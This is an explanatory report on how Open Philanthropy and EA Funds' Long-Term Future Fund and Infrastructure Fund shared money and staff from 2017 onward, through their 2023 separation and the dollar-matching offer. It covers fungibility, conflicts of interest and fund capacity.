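# Open Philanthropy and EA Funds: grants, shared staff and separation, 2017 to 2026

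## The two organisations, and the years when one officer managed both budgets (2017 to 2020)

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation based in San Francisco. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to decide how their money and careers can do the most good, and is the movement's largest funder of work on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy served as the foundation's "outsourced staff" (Coefficient Giving, *The story behind our new name*). It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which researches and recommends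 charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving. It has given more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

EA Funds is far smaller than Open Philanthropy. It pools donations from many people, and a few fund managers choose who receives the money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and online forum and supports local groups, built the platform in early 2017. It had four funds, one for global health, one for animal welfare and two that are relevant to this report. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, mostly for work on risks from AI, until it closed in August 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which began as the EA Community Fund, supports effective altruism groups, research and shared services. EA Funds says it separated from CEA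 in 2020, although both stayed within the same charity, Effective Ventures. It rejoined CEA in mid-2025.

In 2017 and 2018, one person ran two of the EA Funds and also made grants for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later gave the LTFF and the EAIF money for what it calls regranting, in which a second funder chooses the final recipients. Those grants came from its program for growing the community that works on catastrophic risks, now called the Capacity Building program. The chairs of both funds also later took jobs in that program, and the two organisations separated in 2023.

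### Why a large funder might want a small one beside it

In *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, Holden Karnofsky (2015) described time as Open Philanthropy's scarcest resource and concluded that the organisation should lean towards fewer, larger grants. Larger grants let staff give away more money for the same amount of checking, or check each grant more closely on the same budget. For a team with no track record, he thought $100,000 to $250,000 was often about right, enough to fund a few people full-time for a year or two. Even these grants, at the small end of the scale, were far larger than the $20,000 someone might request to spend half a year learning machine learning.

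As grants get smaller, the work of vetting them shrinks much more slowly. For a $20,000 grant, an evaluator still has to understand the plan, find out who the applicant is, talk to a referee and think about what could go wrong, and somebody has to handle the payment. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, suggested as a rule of thumb that ten times as much money deserves about five times as many hours of vetting. Applied to single grants, the rule would give a $2 million grant 25 times the hours of a $20,000 one, so the small grant would still take four times as many hours per dollar. In practice, hours per dollar varied far more than that. In the same comparison, one funder spent 4,500 hours to move $340,000, while another spent 7,200 hours on $500 million.

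Small applicants can also be harder to judge. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy made this point in 2019 in reply to *EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous complaint that new projects could not get funders to consider them. The grantmaker wrote that Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easy grants, and that each further one took more effort because the case was confusing, the team was inexperienced, or nobody knew the people.

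A separate fund with its own evaluators can take on this work, and an open application form can bring in people whom no program officer has met. Kerry Vaughan (2017) gave further reasons on CEA's behalf in *EA Funds beta launch*. A small fund could back odd or risky projects that might embarrass Open Philanthropy. It could also make grants that were too urgent or too small to justify going through Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, and Tuna. Because Open Philanthropy tried to limit its share of any grantee's budget, a second funder could cover the rest.

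### One manager, two funds and a larger budget elsewhere

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced EA Funds on 8 February 2017. Elie Hassenfeld managed the global health fund and Lewis Bollard the animal welfare fund. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, managed both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) said that CEA chose staff from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy because it respected their judgement most, and because they knew what Open Philanthropy planned to fund and so could see the gaps. It also disclosed that Beckstead was a trustee of CEA and that the community fund could give money to CEA.

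Some donors asked at once what the arrangement added. If the same officer directs both pots, a donation may only replace money that Open Philanthropy would have given anyway, a problem of fungibility that people in the movement call "funging". Vaughan answered with an argument about Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", meaning the least valuable grant it would still make. If a fund manager found nothing better than Open Philanthropy's existing grantees, the manager would give them the fund's money, Open Philanthropy would give them that much less, and each donated dollar would in effect add a dollar to Open Philanthropy's budget. Since CEA thought that last dollar was probably worth more than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, even this worst case looked good. The argument gives a donation a minimum value but gives donors no reason to expect more, so a separate fund was worth having only if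 its manager found grants that Open Philanthropy would not make.

Vaughan also had a practical reason for choosing Open Philanthropy program officers as fund managers. Nobody knew how much people would donate, and the officers already followed these fields for their jobs, so they could spend "little additional time" on the donations if the amounts were small. CEA considered this an advantage, but it also saw risks in concentrating money with one funder's staff, including shared biases and too much caution about reputation. In the long run, it aimed to have Open Philanthropy officers make up no more than half of the managers. After a three-month trial, CEA decided to continue. *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* described it as "impressed with the community response".

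By the middle of 2018 Beckstead's two funds had each made one public grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had given about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports research on existential risk, and the community fund had given about $83,000 to EA Sweden. The Long-Term Future Fund still held more than $1 million, and the community fund almost $600,000. (CEA later found that its spring balances included donations that never arrived, so the true sums may have been somewhat lower.) Evan Gaensbauer (2018) published these figures on 23 July in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* and urged donors to stop giving to both funds until CEA had a plan for them. The other two fund managers had paid out much more that spring, with Hassenfeld granting $1.5 million in April and Bollard $750,000 over March and April.

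Gaensbauer also quoted an April update in which Beckstead said he would not review unsolicited proposals for small new projects. He had no time to vet them properly, and he thought that besides wasting money, a badly vetted project might represent important ideas poorly, or linger after failing and keep a better project from taking its place. He expected to make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he already knew. He said small applicants should try EA Grants, a separate CEA programme. When Gaensbauer looked, EA Grants was closed to applications, with no date given for reopening.

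Beckstead replied the same day that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, and that he had focused there because its budget was larger. He had just recommended grants that would empty both funds. He was hopeful about EA Grants and BERI as funders of new projects. Once those programmes matured, he expected most remaining funding gaps to reflect disagreement with grantmakers rather than a lack of money.

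The final grants did little to calm the critics. More than $1 million went to five organisations that any engaged donor could have named: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality, 80,000 Hours, Founders Pledge and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) itself. In his published rationale, Beckstead conceded that they were much less short of money than before, and suggested child care and better electronics for staff as possible uses. He explained his choice in August in CEA's *EA Funds an update from CEA* (2018). He had wanted Open Philanthropy to make larger grants in these areas but had been unable to make that happen, so he used the funds to top them up. That was a reasonable use of the money for a donor who shared his view, but it was also close to what sceptics had predicted in 2017.

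A manager with a larger budget elsewhere has little reason to use the smaller one. Every good grant that fits the large budget goes there, and the rest are small, unfamiliar and slow to vet, so an hour spent on them moves less money than an hour at the main job. The plan was for Beckstead to fund whatever he could not fund through Open Philanthropy, without spending much time on it. CEA had counted the low demand on his time as an advantage, but it proved to be the plan's weakness. Beckstead said in August that he had found fewer such grants than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own spending in these areas grew quickly, and that the hours needed to search for more would be better spent at Open Philanthropy.

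Bollard is a difficult case for this argument because he also worked at Open Philanthropy, yet his fund made grants often. Gaensbauer called both Bollard and Hassenfeld Open Philanthropy program officers, but Hassenfeld came from GiveWell, as Giving What We Can's *Introducing EA Funds* correctly states. (Vaughan had made the same mistake in February 2017, before GiveWell and Open Philanthropy formally separated.) The relevant comparison is therefore between Bollard and Beckstead, who had the same employer. Bollard's fund made many small grants, which suggests that he had found a use for it that his main budget did not cover. A small fund can therefore work even if its manager also has a job at the large funder, but someone has to want the grants that only the small fund can make and have time to find them.

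Beckstead told CEA in April that he was interested in stepping down, and the search for successors began in late May. Gaensbauer's post came later, so it did not prompt his departure. The public did not know about these plans, and in his reply of 23 July Beckstead still described a manager with more time as a possibility "under consideration". CEA said in August that it regretted not having been more open.

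### Committees and open applications

The August update changed both the management of the funds and CEA's case for them. CEA no longer assumed that fund managers would easily find grants as good as those their employers made, and it now worried that drawing managers only from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell might narrow the range of views behind funding decisions. That autumn it replaced single managers with committees on three of the four funds. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* lists the members.

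| Fund | Manager until mid-2018 | From late 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Nick Beckstead | Matt Fallshaw (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu; advisers Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer |
| EA Community Fund, renamed EA Meta Fund | Nick Beckstead | Luke Ding (chair), Denise Melchin, Matt Wage, Alex Foster, Tara MacAulay; adviser Nick Beckstead |
| Animal Welfare Fund | Lewis Bollard | Lewis Bollard (chair), Jamie Spurgeon, Natalie Cargill, Toni Adleberg |
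| Global Development Fund | Elie Hassenfeld | Elie Hassenfeld alone, as "something of a control group" |

Beckstead stopped making grant decisions but stayed on as an adviser to both of his old funds. The new teams were to make grants three times a year, on fixed dates.

The kind of grant the LTFF made changed quickly. In early 2019 the fund accepted applications for a month, then reopened for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). According to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), the next round paid $415,697 to 13 recipients, most of them individuals, an average of about $32,000 each. One individual received $10,000 to learn enough machine learning to start on AI safety research. AI Safety Camp, which introduces newcomers to such research, received $41,000. Beckstead had said he could not vet small, barely tested projects like these.

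Even with the form, the fund still made grants to people its managers knew. Zhu wrote up four of the 13 grants and disclosed in three of them that the recipient was a friend or a current or former housemate. Another manager added an assessment of the applicant who was then living with Zhu. Habryka complained that the fund could mostly choose only among the projects that happened to apply, and guessed that the August round was about 25% less cost-effective than the previous one.

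The Meta Fund, by contrast, received far fewer applications than it expected when it first invited them. Its earlier grantees had all come through personal networks. One of its managers, replying to the same 2019 complaint about vetting, said the team could have vetted more. About half of the applicants were clearly not good enough, and the fund supported roughly a quarter. A year later it was still getting around 12 applications per round. An open application form helps when people already have plans and are waiting for funding, and in 2019 this was more true of AI safety than of community building.

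Wage replaced Fallshaw as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in mid-2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Zhu left in early 2020. Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, who had backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research, joined in time for a round of 12 grants worth $394,200, listed in EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020). In November, the LTFF received three times as many applications as in the previous round, and twice as many that its managers scored as good. It attributed the increase mostly to better outreach. The fund supported ten projects in that round with up to $355,000 and made one grant of up to $150,000 outside the usual cycle.

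All the managers were still volunteers, and Beckstead was still an adviser. In a public question session that December, hosted by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Habryka described the fund as moving towards something like venture funding, in which it would back people early and other funders would take over once a project was established. The fund had little choice, because supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used up almost its whole budget. Gleave also thought its light process suited small grants but did not allow it to hold large grantees to account. The LTFF was now doing work that Open Philanthropy was not, and it relied on larger funders to keep supporting the projects that succeeded.

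It spent $1.4 million in 2020. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the managers thought they could spend between $3 million and $8 million the following year, and they had begun asking larger funders for the difference.

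## Open Philanthropy as main funder, with shared chairs (2021 to mid-2023)

By the spring of 2021 the LTFF and the EAIF both wanted to spend much more than they had. EA Funds reported that May that the LTFF had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, for $1 million to $1.5 million. Those two funders already split some costs. When the LTFF granted up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge, they agreed that the first $120,000 of any Survival and Flourishing Fund grant to Krueger would go back to the LTFF. The EAIF had $1.8 million in hand and expected to want $3 million to $6 million for the year. *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more* (2021) estimated that the EAIF's usual donors would probably leave it about $1 million short, with a range from nothing to $2.8 million.

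Open Philanthropy came in that autumn. In 2022 it supplied most of the EAIF's new money and a large part of the LTFF's.

### The grants

The first grant was $500,000 for the EAIF. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* names Claire Zabel, a program officer, as the grant's investigator, and Longterm Wiki's copy of that page dates the grant to October 2021. EA Funds' *September-December 2021* lists 68 EAIF grants worth about $2.4 million, nearly five times Open Philanthropy's award. They included $270,500 for Gi Effektivt, a Norwegian donation platform, and $4,000 for a survey of mental health problems among effective altruists. The table shows the October award and the seven that followed, as Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures list them.

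| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $500,000 | Regranting by the EAIF |
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 | Regranting by the EAIF and the LTFF over two years |
| August 2022 | $573,000 | Operating expenses, mainly salaries for technology and grant logistics |
| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | Regranting by the EAIF |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | $150,000 for operating expenses, the rest for regranting by both funds |
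| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Regranting by both funds, and operating expenses |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Regranting by both funds, and operating expenses |
| January 2025 | $602,000 | Operating expenses, mainly salaries for operations and grant logistics |
| **Total** | **$25,933,513** | |

The total excludes $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave CEA in March 2018 for a separate discretionary fund, described in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*. There is no sign of a later grant to EA Funds. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* counts seven grants under EA Funds' name, which matches the table if the first one is recorded under CEA's. That count would not include anything Open Philanthropy gave CEA after EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025.

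In February 2022 Open Philanthropy committed two years of funding. In 2023 it renewed its support at shorter intervals. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* describes the May award as following one made three months earlier.

The usual figures for how much the funds depended on Open Philanthropy come from Linch and calebp (2023), *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. These are the forum names of Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. They wrote that Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding and 84% of the EAIF's in 2022. These are shares of the donations received that year, which a footnote gives as $7.4 million for the LTFF and $10 million for the EAIF, so Open Philanthropy gave about $3 million and $8.4 million. Both funds paid out more than they received, about $12 million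 and $13 million, so Open Philanthropy's money equalled roughly 25% of the LTFF's payouts and 65% of the EAIF's. On either measure, Open Philanthropy was the EAIF's main funder and one of several donors to the LTFF, though a very large one.

The two sums total about $11.4 million, close to the $12.7 million Open Philanthropy awarded for regranting in 2022. Most of the two-year grant seems to have counted towards its first year, which may be why new awards followed so soon.

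Open Philanthropy also came to cover the whole operations budget of EA Funds, about $700,000 a year for all four funds, so EA Funds could pass every dollar from the public on to grantees. But this meant that Open Philanthropy was in effect paying the salary of Parikh, who was in charge of EA Funds and was its only full-time employee.

For small donors, the fixed grants brought back the old worry about fungibility, as Linch and calebp acknowledged.

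### One team on both sides

Asya Bergal joined the LTFF as a fund manager in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and took a job at Open Philanthropy that April. Max Daniel joined the EAIF in March 2021, became chair in the middle of the year and moved to Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both kept their chairs. At Open Philanthropy they worked on the EA Community Growth (Longtermism) team, the later Capacity Building program, which was also the team that paid for the funds' regranting. ("Longtermist" work aims to improve the long-run future, in practice mostly by reducing catastrophic risks.)

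By late 2022, Zabel led the team that financed both funds, as its senior program officer, and managed the funds' chairs, Bergal and Daniel, in their day jobs. As a board member of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that housed EA Funds, Zabel also met regularly with Parikh, the head of EA Funds, to hear how things were going and advise on daily matters and strategy. Open Philanthropy paid Bergal and Daniel for their day jobs, but they did their fund work as volunteers.

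The EAIF existed to build the effective altruism community, which was close to what Zabel's team had a budget for. This is a simpler explanation for Open Philanthropy's funding than the shared chairs, which fit the dates poorly. The EAIF had already received its $500,000, its part of the February 2022 grants and the $4.9 million of September when Daniel joined Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the EAIF got 84% of its donations from Open Philanthropy although they shared a chair for only the last two months, while the fund that shared its chair all year got 40%.

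The arrangement also differed from Beckstead's earlier double role because Bergal and Daniel led committees, and most of the other members worked outside Open Philanthropy. Several of those members, however, worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Oliver Habryka of the LTFF ran Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2022. Zhang worked at Rethink Priorities, and Peter Wildeford of the EAIF co-directed it; Open Philanthropy gave it $2.7 million for AI governance research in March 2022. A fund manager could therefore have reason to care about Open Philanthropy's opinion without working there, and replacing the chairs would not change that, though none of this shows that anyone made a biased decision.

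### Dividing the applicants

The two organisations divided the work mainly by grant size. EA Funds specialised in grants below $300,000. Linch and calebp counted more than 300 of these in 2022 and thought no other funder in effective altruism made as many. Individuals and new projects could use a small grant to find out whether they were suited to the work, then apply to a funder that made larger grants. Zabel thought the funds had often supported projects that looked valuable to Open Philanthropy but that its staff had never come across.

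MATS, which pairs promising AI alignment researchers with established mentors, is probably the best example. The LTFF gave $316,000 for an eight-week programme. In 2022, Open Philanthropy put about $5 million into MATS through three organisations. This is close to the venture model Habryka described in 2020.

In practice, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds overlapped, because Open Philanthropy also made small grants. In 2022 it made more than twenty grants of under $100,000 in AI risk and community growth, including $45,000 for a YouTube channel about effective altruism and $52,500 for one person's career change. Someone with a project like these could reasonably have applied to either funder.

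The LTFF and the EAIF may also have had a rule that people who had received Open Philanthropy money, or might do so later, were ineligible by default. A forum user who understood this to be the policy asked in August 2023 whether it would continue, but Bergal's published account of the fund does not mention it. If the rule existed, it had exceptions. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI honest and controllable, received $72,000 from the LTFF for a retreat and $265,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support. The founders of Hofvarpnir Studios, which ran computing clusters for AI safety researchers, received $50,000 from the EAIF, and Open Philanthropy gave the studio $1.4 million. These grants would fit a default against paying twice for the same work, but not a ban on funding the same people.

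The two funders shared judgements as well as applicants. In a 2023 comment on Bergal's account, a former LTFF manager recalled that part-time managers didn't have enough time to evaluate new organisations with substantial budgets. The fund therefore leaned towards individuals, and for larger requests it was more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation of the person or organisation. The former manager also said that fund managers relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money.

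This is probably the most serious cost of closeness in the whole period, if the recollection is accurate.

When a second funder relies on Open Philanthropy's judgment, an applicant whom Open Philanthropy has misjudged loses two chances of funding. However, the recollection covers only larger requests, which were a small part of the LTFF's work.

Asya Bergal describes the benefits in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Reading the open applications gave Bergal a sense of what people wanted to work on, and so of what Open Philanthropy might fund. The experience also led Bergal to push colleagues at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster, simplify their procedures and look into some areas sooner. These gains to it are plausible, but Bergal gives no examples or figures for them. In return, the LTFF got money, a chair and access to a larger funder's opinions.

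### November 2022

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did a major funder, the FTX Future Fund. The fund had committed about $160 million in grants, according to Longterm Wiki. Its team, which included Nick Beckstead, resigned on 10 November. Some grantees, including the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation in India, learned of the collapse from the effective altruism forum. The Indian group had expected several years of support for its work with gifted children, and told Devex that it had heard nothing from FTX's foundation (*What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*).

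Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now faced many more requests for funding. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022), it invited affected grantees to apply. Its capital had shrunk over the year, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. Within days, Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and community growth. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing commitments and could still make urgent grants that looked clearly good.

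The pause ended around the turn of the year, and Karnofsky explained the new funding bar on 30 January 2023. Staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, and some from the defunct FTX funders, in tiers. They then worked out what the organisation could afford. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% would exhaust it in 50, so the choice of horizon mattered less than one might expect. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund tier five under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

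About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist grants, by value, would have ranked in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have met the new bar. He expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise, since so many good projects had lost their other funder. However, middling projects had become much less likely to get funding.

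On 6 December 2022, a forum user asked about reports that the EAIF had stopped making grants and stopped paying some it had already approved. The user's post, *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking* (2022), cited two people, one of whom knew of applicants with an email confirming the pause. The user could find no official explanation. The cause could have been Open Philanthropy's pause, difficulties at Effective Ventures, or something else.

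The higher bar affected both funds. When Linch and calebp estimated in August 2023 how much the EAIF should spend, they started from its past spending and kept the part they believed would clear Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. They had only brief input from Open Philanthropy and had not checked the result with it. For the LTFF, they used a bar that Bergal had estimated after November 2022 from funding gaps across the field. There is a good argument that funders with the same goals should use similar bars, because otherwise money goes to weaker projects while better ones wait. But a mistake in Open Philanthropy's ranking could then carry over into the funds.

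### A fund that outgrew its managers

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant stayed between about $35,000 and $38,000, so the growth came almost entirely from making more grants. The share of applications it funded rose from 16% to 30%.

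FTX's collapse cannot explain most of this, because the later period began eight months before it. Bergal had replaced three application rounds a year with rolling applications, and considered this the most important change of those years. Rolling applications brought in projects that other funders never saw. They also removed the quiet months between rounds, so managers with other jobs had to track separate deadlines all year.

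The fund usually had about five managers, who each worked 3 to 10 hours a week. About 17 applications arrived each week, so the managers had between one and three hours for each, including the ones they rejected. Usually only one manager evaluated an application, while Bergal assigned the work, gave a second opinion and followed up on deadlines. Managers also left often, and Bergal had to spend more time on newer managers' evaluations. Bergal said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

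Applicants noticed the delays. The median reply time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though Bergal called that figure very unstable. The two figures cover different periods, but a mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time. Bergal thought reliability was worst after FTX collapsed. More people applied, each decision mattered more because less money was available elsewhere, and at least one manager was busy with the aftermath.

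To save time, Bergal had also stopped requiring detailed payout reports and let some grantees stay out of the public record. Grants that the LTFF did not report publicly made up 11% of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal defended both changes as a way to make more good grants, and accepted that others might disagree. Both changes made it harder for donors to see where the LTFF's judgement differed from Open Philanthropy's, and that difference was the main reason to give to the fund.

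Bergal's job at Open Philanthropy was part of the problem, as Beckstead's had been, but most of the other managers also had demanding jobs. The former manager who commented on Bergal's account wanted full-time staff, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was less sure, because hiring people who seemed weaker had meant rereading whole applications to check their summaries, which further slowed the slowest part of the fund's work. Bergal planned to spend the remaining months as chair on recruitment and leave any larger reorganisation to a successor.

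## The separation of August 2023 and the matched donations

Bergal had only a few months left as chair because EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had agreed to separate. EA Funds announced this on 2 August 2023, in a post by Parikh that included a passage by Zabel. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy staff had approached Parikh with proposals for making EA Funds "legibly independent", so that outsiders could see that it made its own decisions. According to Parikh, both sides had become keener on this since the FTX Future Fund shut down.

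### What changed and what stayed the same

Parikh gave six aims for the separation. It might bring more varied views into funding decisions and leave small and medium-sized projects less reliant on a single funder. People might become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds' team might feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy, and could pursue work they found more promising than Open Philanthropy did. A mistake by either organisation would be less likely to hurt the other.

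The aim of feeling less beholden came from Parikh's conversations with several fund managers, who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker evaluating EA Funds thought necessary. Some of the deference therefore came from the managers themselves, and new chairs would not automatically end it.

The two organisations made three changes. Daniel stepped down as chair of the EAIF on the day of the announcement, and Bergal planned to leave the LTFF in October. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with an offer to match donations for six months. Parikh stopped meeting Zabel for advice and would instead meet a member of the Effective Ventures board who did not work at Open Philanthropy.

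Open Philanthropy's staff could still help choose grants. Parikh wrote only that EA Funds was "unlikely" to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and that this was not a strong commitment. When a commenter welcomed the end of all overlap, Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, replied that this was not the plan. An Open Philanthropy employee could still be an ordinary fund manager, though presumably only a minority of managers would be Open Philanthropy employees.

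Open Philanthropy also gave some money in the same way as before. EA Funds wanted to seek out information security projects, and Linch and calebp expected Open Philanthropy to pay for that programme at first. In August Parikh did not know who would cover operating costs, but Open Philanthropy's December 2023 grant again included money for them.

One reader asked why the chairs were leaving before EA Funds had found replacements. Parikh had already warned that replacements would be hard to find. Parikh soon became interim chair of the EAIF, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes Parikh as interim chair of the LTFF as well. The change was intended to make funding less concentrated, but it left Parikh running EA Funds and both of these funds.

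### The terms of the match

Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that other people gave to the LTFF or the EAIF, up to $3.5 million per fund. A fund that raised $1.75 million from other donors would receive the full $3.5 million, for a total of $5.25 million.

Zabel explained that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and thought them worth supporting, and that donors should not read it as a "strong endorsement", especially of the funds' future work. Open Philanthropy had found the funds' processes reasonable in the past, and it wanted other grantmakers in its fields as a guard against its own blind spots. But it also wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best.

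The offer excluded the largest funders. Open Philanthropy would not match anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk reduction. Zabel explained that matching such gifts could make the funds more dependent on the field's current major donors. A single foundation could have closed the LTFF's funding gap, but it would then have become the fund's new dominant donor.

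The match also required the funds to keep operating broadly as they had before, which fits poorly with the fifth aim. The funds were free to try things that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, but they could lose the match if they changed too much.

### The sums behind the appeal

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was close to running out of money. Its *April 2023* (2023) reports spending of about $1 million a month from March to May and reserves of $992,870 on 3 July, enough for roughly one more month at that rate.

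Parikh assumed the fund could spend $1 million a month well. On recent trends, it would receive about $120,000 a month in donations, and the match would raise that to $360,000. That left a gap of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months. Since each new dollar would bring two more, Parikh divided the gap by three and asked for about $1.27 million in extra donations.

This figure did not account for the cap. With the $720,000 the fund already expected, donations would have totalled about $2 million, and matching all of it would have cost Open Philanthropy nearly $4 million, but it had promised at most $3.5 million. To reach $6 million, the LTFF needed $2.5 million from other donors, about $1.78 million more than it expected. In their appeal of 29 August, Linch and calebp accounted for the cap, added $200,000 per fund for operating costs, and so asked for about $2 million extra. The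 EAIF's smaller request stayed within its cap.

| Over six months | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Target for grants | $6 million | $4.8 million |
| Expected donations | $720,000 | $402,000 |
| Expected donations plus match | $2.16 million | $1.2 million |
| Gap | $3.84 million | $3.6 million |
| Extra donations requested on 2 August | $1.27 million | $1.2 million |
| Extra donations needed, allowing for the cap | $1.78 million | $1.2 million |
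| Extra donations requested on 29 August, with operating costs | about $2 million | $1.3 million |

The LTFF's managers differed in how sure they were that the fund could use all this money well. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would go to some of the best opportunities Habryka had seen as a grantmaker, but was unsure about funding beyond about $2 million. Many of these opportunities came from MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun in the programme. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them and thought the LTFF could use another $2 million to $3 million. Both statements support the claim that the fund was short of money, but by less than the $3.84 million in the first post.

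Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the funds as $140 in three months. Tyler Maule, a commenter, found this hard to believe, because many of the grants were stipends for six to twelve months and the LTFF could pay half now and the rest when larger donors arrived. Eth answered that more money would mean more grants, rather than larger ones, and that delaying payments would cause other problems, which Eth did not specify. Maule's suggestion would have let the fund start more projects with the same cash, but the fund would have been promising money it might never receive.

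### What the match raised

By 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, the LTFF had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million, and the EAIF about $500,000. The match brought these totals to $3.3 million and $1.5 million. Zhang wrote that the funds were no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months, although the LTFF could now spend only about $550,000 a month and the EAIF $250,000, well short of their targets.

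By 21 December, the LTFF had reached its cap, but the EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million. Zhang suggested that anyone undecided between the two give to the EAIF. The managers also planned to narrow the EAIF's focus, partly so that individual donors could judge it more easily. They set out the plan in *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (2023), by Linch, calebp and Barnes, and added a note there on 2 January 2024 that the match stood at about $1.5 million. Ten days later, Barnes, Linch and calebp told donors in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* (2024) that about $2 million was still unclaimed and that the offer would end on 2 February.

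Most of it stayed unclaimed. In its payout report of May 2024, the EAIF counted about $1.2 million in individual donations since the end of August, of which Open Philanthropy had matched about $1 million. Its share was therefore about $2 million, and some $1.5 million of the offer went unused. (Donations from the first four weeks of the match may have added a little.)

Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million of a possible $7 million. Its fixed grants of February and May 2023 totaled $6.52 million, including some operating costs. The two sums are hard to compare because neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures says what period those grants covered. If each grant covered three months, Open Philanthropy offered slightly more through the match than it had given in fixed grants, but ended up giving about $1 million less. If they covered a full year, the match was more generous.

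The December award of about $5 million probably paid for most of the match. The amount is close to the LTFF's $3.5 million plus what the EAIF had drawn by then, though neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures describes the award as payment for the match.

Both funds spent far less than their targets. The LTFF paid out $5.36 million in the 11 months to March 2024, or about $490,000 a month. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023 and then fell back to about its level in early 2023, as one would expect if money had been the main limit.

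The EAIF's low spending is harder to explain. It paid out only $1.39 million in nine and a half months, or about $146,000 a month against a target of $800,000, and it had about $2.3 million in reserve when it reported. In January its managers had still described significant funding constraints. The fund was changing its focus and had no permanent chair, and either could have slowed its grantmaking. It may also have had fewer applicants. Its acceptance rate for the period covers 266 applications, while Linch and calebp had given the usual number as about 1,000 a year. The two counts may not be comparable, but if applications had fallen that far, the funding gap that donors heard about in August 2023 was probably overstated, because the $800,000 target was based on past spending.

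### Whose money a donation moved

Linch and calebp argued that the match made donations less fungible than they had been under the fixed grants. This was true of the funds' own budgets, because each $1 donated added $3 to a fund until it reached its cap.

Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably spend the matching $2 on other grants in its longtermist portfolio. A donor who gave $1 to the LTFF was therefore also moving $2 from Open Philanthropy's own grants to the LTFF's.

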